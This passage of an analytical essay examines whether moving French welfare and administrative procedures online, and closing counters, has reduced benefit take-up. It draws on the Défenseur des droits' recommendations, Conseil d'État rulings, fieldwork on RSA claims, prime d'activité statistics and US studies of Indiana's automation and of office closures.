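The Défenseur des droits has made its main recommendation more demanding over time. In 2019 it asked for a law to keep at least one alternative to every online procedure. By 2022 it wanted users to be able to choose their channel, with online services offered in addition to the counter, telephone and post, not in place of them. In 2025 it recommended that people who had agreed to deal with an administration electronically be able to change their minds at any time, permanently or temporarily.

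The tax authority already comes fairly close to this. It has a complete online service and has kept many counters. 73% of people with a tax problem had it resolved, compared with 59% of people with a CAF problem. The institution thinks the counters may explain the difference, though a mistake on a tax bill may also be easier to correct than a suspended benefit.

The courts have accepted only part of the recommendation. In November 2019 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled on a challenge by La Cimade, an association that supports migrants. It held that the general rules on electronic contact made such contact optional for users. In March 2021 the government issued a decree that made online applications compulsory for some residence permits.

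On 3 June 2022 the Conseil d'État decided that the state may impose an online procedure if users keep normal access to the service and can actually exercise their rights. For residence permits, the state must help applicants who cannot manage online. It must also offer another route to anyone who still fails because of the way the platform is designed or works. The court annulled the decree to the extent that it lacked this second guarantee, and the government added one in 2023.

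The ruling gives the woman with the blocked renewal a legal argument, but she can use it only after she has tried the platform, sought help and failed again, while her permit runs out. Under the Défenseur des droits' proposal, she could have gone to the counter from the start. In October 2025 the institution reported that ANEF was still causing people to lose their rights.

In 2019 the Défenseur des droits also recommended a local service bringing together a representative of each benefit body, the tax office and the employment service, with a social worker and a digital adviser. The government responded by opening the France services centres, but staffed them with people with general training who help visitors with the procedures of several administrations. In 2022 the institution judged that the centres met the need "at least on paper", but criticised gaps in what they covered and short-term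 funding for digital support. The centres make online procedures easier to use, and an adviser can help someone submit an RSA claim. However, advisers cannot settle the case, as staff at the former counters could, because the decision remains with the administration responsible for the benefit.

*Proposition de loi tendant à la réouverture des accueils physiques* (Obono, Bernalicis and colleagues, 2023), a bill to reopen physical reception in public services, would have gone further. Danièle Obono, a deputy for the left-wing party La France insoumise, led the work on it. Under the text adopted by the Assemblée nationale, nobody may be forced to use online procedures, and users could ask at every stage to deal with the administration by post or to see a member of staff within a reasonable time. The Conseil d'État did not require this free choice. However, the article sets no staffing level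 of the kind Guillaud wants, and a "reasonable time" could mean a long wait.

Deputies passed the bill at first reading on 30 November 2023, by 122 votes to 29 with 37 abstentions, according to *LÉGISLATURE 16* (2023), a page on the parliamentary vote-tracking site Datan. The bill then went to the Sénat, which printed the text but has apparently not voted on it, so it has not become law.

Senators seem to accept the diagnosis. In September 2025 a cross-party inquiry published its conclusions in *Faciliter l'accès aux services publics* (Havet, 2025). In its summary of the report, the Sénat calls access through several channels a necessity and cites polling from December 2024 in which use of the telephone and face-to-face contact had stayed relatively stable. But a report of this kind is not binding on prefectures or CAFs.

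## Does moving services online make fewer people claim their benefits?

The French state expected online claims to increase take-up by sparing people the trip, the queue and the embarrassment of explaining their finances in person. It has made this case most fully for the prime d'activité, which it launched in January 2016 with every step available on the CAF website. The *Rapport d’évaluation de la prime d’activité* (2017), which the social ministry's directorate for social cohesion (DGCS) prepared for Parliament, presents online procedures as a way to improve access to rights.

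In 2011, a fifth of the people who were missing out on the RSA and thought they might be eligible said they hadn't claimed because the procedures were too complicated. Stigma also kept people away from the RSA activité, the part of the RSA that topped up low wages until 2016. Workers associated it with the minimum income for people who had no earnings, and DGCS expected an online claim to feel less shameful. The CAF also put a simulator online so people could check whether they qualified before claiming. Users ran 20.6 million simulations, and 44% gave a positive result.

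DGCS also commissioned interviews and group discussions with 76 people, most of them recipients. Those who discussed the procedure strongly approved of claiming online, even if they described themselves as unfamiliar with computers. They still wanted to see or phone an adviser when something went wrong. Since most of them had claimed successfully, their approval is weak evidence about people who tried and failed.

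### How an online procedure can lose claimants

Deville's *Politique de l'absurde* describes people who had a much harder time claiming the RSA around Libourne, a wine-growing area near Bordeaux. In *Enquêter sur les chemins du RSA dans les milieux ruraux*, a review of her book, Bouquet and Pascual report that she spent 21 months in the field between 2014 and 2017, met 38 people and followed nine claims. She also observed the offices and interviewed their staff.

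One of the claimants was a 51-year-old vineyard worker whom she calls M. Taydu. He had lost his job after sick leave and had gone nearly two years without a regular income. As a farm worker he depended on the MSA, which does the CAF's job for agriculture. He wanted to go to its office in Sainte-Foy-la-Grande, about ten kilometres away, where an adviser had once helped him. That office had closed, so he had to go to Libourne, some thirty kilometres away, but his car had broken down.

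The sociologist Deville drove one claimant to the benefits office in December 2015. He told a receptionist that he had problems with his house, meaning that he could no longer pay his bills. Deville heard the receptionist tell him to download a housing aid form, when he needed an appointment to claim the RSA, France's minimum income benefit. He returned for an appointment in June 2016, but staff turned him away because he had not completed the online eligibility test. They sent him to a self-service computer with a sheet of instructions, and he couldn't complete the test there. At another appointment two weeks later, an adviser who had 15 minutes per claimant found his file incomplete and referred him to social services. Even with a sociologist to drive him, he did not receive his first payment until December 2016, a year after his first visit.

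The computer test was only one of his obstacles. Deville argues that digital tools also helped the family benefits funds reorganise their offices. Once people could supposedly manage their claims themselves, the funds closed rural offices and reserved their trained advisers for people with appointments. Everyone else met reception staff who could help with the computers but had no authority to advise on benefits. The funds were also under pressure to save money, since the state's 2013–2017 agreement with the national family benefits fund required a payroll cut of about 3%.

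Claimants also took over work that staff used to do, the same shift the Défenseur des droits described. Those who struggled with it most were the most likely to end up in the self-service area, where the staff were the least qualified. Yet official statistics would count M. Taydu as a recipient from December 2016 and would not show that he had spent a year trying to claim.

Mazet (2017) argues in *Conditionnalités implicites et production d’inégalités* that an online procedure adds what he calls implicit conditions to the legal ones, because a claimant also needs the equipment and the ability to use it. He drew on existing surveys of internet use and his own 2016 study of four organisations that helped users of a CAF in the Paris region. The organisations' staff were increasingly setting up email accounts and completing declarations for people, and some kept clients' access codes in their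 desk drawers.

But people with digital skills can also have trouble with online procedures. Mazet also cites a survey at a CAF reception area, where 70% of the people who had come to complete online procedures used the internet every day. Someone can be comfortable sending messages on a phone and still struggle with a site designed for a computer, or fear that a wrong answer will stop their benefits.

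Gardenier and Fleurdorge (2025), in *Comprendre la dématérialisation de l’accès aux droits*, found that organisations in Montpellier had responded very differently to the move online. They held about fifteen interviews with officials and association staff, and observed training sessions for people who help the public with digital procedures. The disability office, the pension fund and the municipal welfare centre still handled all their procedures in person. The CAF kept its reception open but sent simpler cases to France services centres, while the prefecture had moved everything online. A social worker told them that cybercafés were selling prefecture appointments for 20 euros.

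An administration can therefore offer online procedures without giving up face-to-face service. But Gardenier and Fleurdorge did not interview claimants or measure take-up, so they cannot say whether more people received their benefits from the organisations that kept their counters open.

Help from outside the administration is also uneven. Okbani (2023), in *Dématérialisation et inégalités d’accès aux droits sociaux*, accepts that online services make things easier for most people. But the social workers she studied in Bouches-du-Rhône disagreed about whether online forms were part of their job. Some took charge of the whole claim, while others sent people elsewhere or helped only those who had their password, so a claimant's chances could depend on which social worker she saw.

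### Why a high rate does not prove the case

These studies explain how people lose months of benefits, but their designs can't establish whether fewer people claim overall. That would require an estimate of how many people would have claimed if the procedure had stayed on paper. Mazet acknowledged in 2019 that no figures then measured the effect of dematerialisation on non-take-up, although reception staff and association workers all described a large problem.

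Non-take-up was already high before most of the move online. According to Deville, an official 2011 survey put non-take-up of the basic RSA at 36%. Hannafi and colleagues estimated 34% for 2018, and DREES (2026) considers its range of 33 to 37% for the end of 2021 close to that figure. Deville cites the lack of improvement up to 2018 as evidence against the state's promise, but warns that the 2011 and 2018 methods are not strictly comparable. The same figures are also hard to reconcile with the claim that online procedures caused a large rise in non-take-up.

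The people who miss out could change even if the take-up rate doesn't. Suppose that 1.6 million households are entitled to the RSA, and that online claiming brings in 50,000 of them but drives away another 50,000. The rate stays the same, but if the newcomers are owed 80 euros a month and the people driven away are owed 500, the poorest households have lost a great deal.

Office closures make the comparison harder. If a CAF puts its forms online and closes two rural offices in the same year, a fall in claims could come from either change. Guillaud could reasonably reply that the website made the closures possible, so their effects are also effects of going online. But what to do still depends on which change caused the fall. If it was the closures, the CAF could reopen the offices and keep the website for everyone who finds it useful.

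### Did the prime d'activité prove the state right?

The prime d'activité is the best French counterexample to Guillaud's argument. It replaced the RSA activité. Domingo and Pucci (2014) found in *Impact du non-recours sur l’efficacité du RSA « activité » seul* that nearly seven in ten households eligible for that earlier benefit were not receiving it in December 2010. The government forecast take-up of 50% for the prime d'activité in 2016. The DGCS estimated that take-up had reached 73% and attributed this partly to simpler, largely online procedures.

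The national family benefits fund, CNAF (2017), reports that 87% of claims for the prime d'activité arrived digitally in the first year. Mazet lists it among the benefits that people could claim only online, but DGCS reports that they could still submit a paper claim or use a terminal at a CAF. The 2016 figures therefore describe a benefit that people mostly claimed online but could still claim in other ways.

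The 73% is less solid than it looks. DGCS divided the number of actual recipients by the number of eligible households in a simulation. The survey behind the simulation under-represented low-paid workers, which probably made the number of eligible households too small and the rate too high. DGCS itself called the result an upper bound. Later estimates of take-up are much lower:

| Benefit | Estimated take-up | How most people obtained it |
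|---|---|---|
| Prime pour l'emploi, until 2015 | about 95% | Through their tax return |
| RSA activité alone, 2010 | about 32% | By claiming |
| Prime d'activité, 2016 | 73% at most | By claiming online, or by transfer from the RSA |
| Prime d'activité, 2018 | 61% | Mainly by claiming online |
| Prime d'activité, end of 2021 | 48 to 52% | Mainly by claiming online |

The 2018 rate comes from DREES's estimate of 39% non-take-up, which a deputy quoted in a question to the Assemblée nationale. The methods changed, so the last three rows do not show a reliable decline. The 2016 figure implies about 3.4 million entitled households, while DREES (2026) found 6.6 to 7.1 million at the end of 2021. An annex to a 2026 Sénat report still refers to the 2017 estimate, giving non-take-up as 30%.

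The lowest rate in the table for the prime d'activité is still well above the rate for the RSA activité. But many of the first recipients did not have to claim the benefit, because the funds transferred their files automatically from the RSA. CNAF counted 920,800 such households, or 37% of those receiving the benefit in December 2016.

A rough calculation suggests that these transfers explain only part of the improvement. With 2.49 million recipients and a take-up rate of 73%, there would be about 3.41 million entitled households. Taking the transferred households out of both figures leaves 1.57 million recipients among 2.49 million entitled households, or 63%. That is probably too high, for the same reason as the 73%, but it is almost twice the old rate.

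Other changes could account for much of the remaining difference. The new benefit was open to workers from the age of 18, and to better-paid households than the RSA activité. It also had a new name, and the people DGCS interviewed saw it as a reward for working, without the RSA's associations. For claims made in the first three months of 2016, the funds backdated payments to January, which encouraged people to apply early. These changes coincided with the launch of the online procedure, so the comparison cannot isolate the procedure's effect.

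Take-up changed again in 2019 for reasons that had little to do with the website. After the gilets jaunes protests, the government announced a large increase in the prime d'activité. DREES's *La prime d'activité* (2020) reports that the number of recipients grew by 42.7% that year. People had already been able to claim online for three years. The higher payment probably made more households eligible, and the political argument over it publicised the benefit widely.

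The prime d'activité shows that an online benefit need not reach fewer people than the one it replaces. It is weaker evidence that claiming online helped. It is even weaker evidence about the RSA, because prime d'activité recipients usually have a job and recent payslips, while an RSA claimant may have neither.

### What better tests have found

One French experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect, although it tested personal help, not websites. The CAFs offer *rendez-vous des droits*, appointments where an adviser reviews everything someone might be entitled to. In an early survey, 63% of the people who could receive a benefit obtained it after an appointment. DREES's *Lutte contre le non-recours* (2020) notes that this does not prove the appointments worked, because nobody knows what those people would have done without them. DREES therefore set up an experiment with the Paris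 School of Economics, the national family benefits fund and the employment service.

DREES's *Le non-recours aux prestations sociales* (2020) reports that attending an appointment increased the share of people who obtained a new benefit within six months by nearly a third. The appointments increased take-up of the RSA, the prime d'activité and housing aid, but not of help with health insurance. DREES attributes much of the gain to help filling in the forms. If an adviser's help raises take-up, removing it without an adequate replacement should lower take-up, though not necessarily by the same amount.

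*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), by Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer, examines what happened after the US state of Indiana hired IBM to automate its welfare services. In about two thirds of counties, remote processing and call centres replaced the caseworkers who had handled people's files. The other counties kept the old system, so Wu and Meyer could compare the two groups over time.

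A year after the change, enrolment had fallen by about 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash aid for families and 4% in Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Wu and Meyer attribute the differences mainly to how hard it was to renew each benefit. Needier people were more likely to drop out at renewal, while the new system discouraged less needy people from applying.

These percentages are falls in the number of recipients, so they can't be compared directly with the French non-take-up rates. If 65 of every 100 entitled households receive a benefit, a 15% fall in recipients leaves about 55, and non-take-up rises from 35% to about 45%.

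Social Security field offices help people apply for disability benefits. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs later. The number of disability recipients fell by about 16% after a closure, but applications fell by only about 10%.

The number of recipients fell by a larger proportion than the number of applicants, which suggests that office closures put off many people who would have qualified, or left them with weaker applications. If the missing applicants had been no more likely to qualify than the others, both numbers should have fallen by about the same proportion. The effects were largest for people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions. Overcrowding at the remaining offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey.

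The direction of these results probably applies to France, because the obstacles are similar. RSA recipients have to file a declaration every quarter, so they can miss a renewal four times a year. M. Taydu found a full waiting room in Libourne after his local office had closed. The size of the effects is much less transferable, because Indiana's system worked so badly that the state abandoned it, and American disability claims require medical evidence that the RSA does not. The Indiana study also measures the loss of caseworkers and the move to remote processing together, so even for Indiana we don't know what effect a good website would have had if the caseworkers had stayed.

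### Why people still have to claim

The prime pour l'emploi, a tax credit for low-paid workers, came close to the automatic aid that Guillaud wants. Workers filled in a box on their tax return and the tax office did the rest. DGCS puts non-take-up at only about 5%. The prime d'activité, which replaced it, had a more difficult online procedure. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 93656*, a deputy complained that the same workers had to estimate their entitlement, submit a claim and declare their income every quarter.

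The tax credit also had disadvantages. The state paid it a year late and calculated it largely from individual earnings, so a low-paid worker with a rich partner could receive it. In 2012 the state spread 2.9 billion euros over more than 6 million tax households, an average of 38 euros a month each. The prime d'activité responds faster to a change in income and directs more of the money to poorer households, but the CAF needs recent information about everyone in the household to do that.

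In the early 2010s, officials considered paying the RSA automatically, following the example of the tax credit. In her interview with Renaissance Numérique, Deville says they soon dropped the idea, partly because the rules were difficult to model and the administration lacked some of the data. She also says there were political reasons, as governments wanted to check claimants for fraud and regarded the effort of applying as proof that a poor person was trying to escape poverty. The practical problems are easier to document than the political motives, and would seriously hinder even a government that wanted everyone to claim.

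The current reform, *solidarité à la source*, removes part of that obstacle. It began with pre-filled quarterly declarations, which cover 6.4 million people receiving the RSA or the prime d'activité. On 8 July 2026 the funds extended pre-filling to first claims made on their website, which could help more than a million new claimants a year, according to Caf's *RSA et prime d'activité* (2026). A worker with three short contracts no longer has to find every payslip and decide which figure to copy from each.

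The finance committee of the Assemblée nationale heard in 2026 that recipients had approved 96% of the pre-filled declarations. That suggests the figures are reliable, although some people may approve a figure because they don't understand it or are afraid to change it. The committee also heard that more accurate calculations had saved 344 million euros. In the same discussion, the reform was also presented as a way to reduce non-take-up. The saving shows that the reform has corrected overpayments, but it doesn't measure how many new people have claimed.

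Pre-filling does not make the RSA automatic, because under the present rules even someone who has never heard of it has to start the claim. The administration cannot work out the amount from income data alone, since it also depends on who lives together and whether a couple has separated. But it could use the data it has to contact people who are probably entitled and ask them to confirm the rest.

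M. Taydu would have gained little from a pre-filled form, since he had almost no income to declare. He needed someone at the MSA to understand that a man who couldn't pay his household bills was asking for the RSA.
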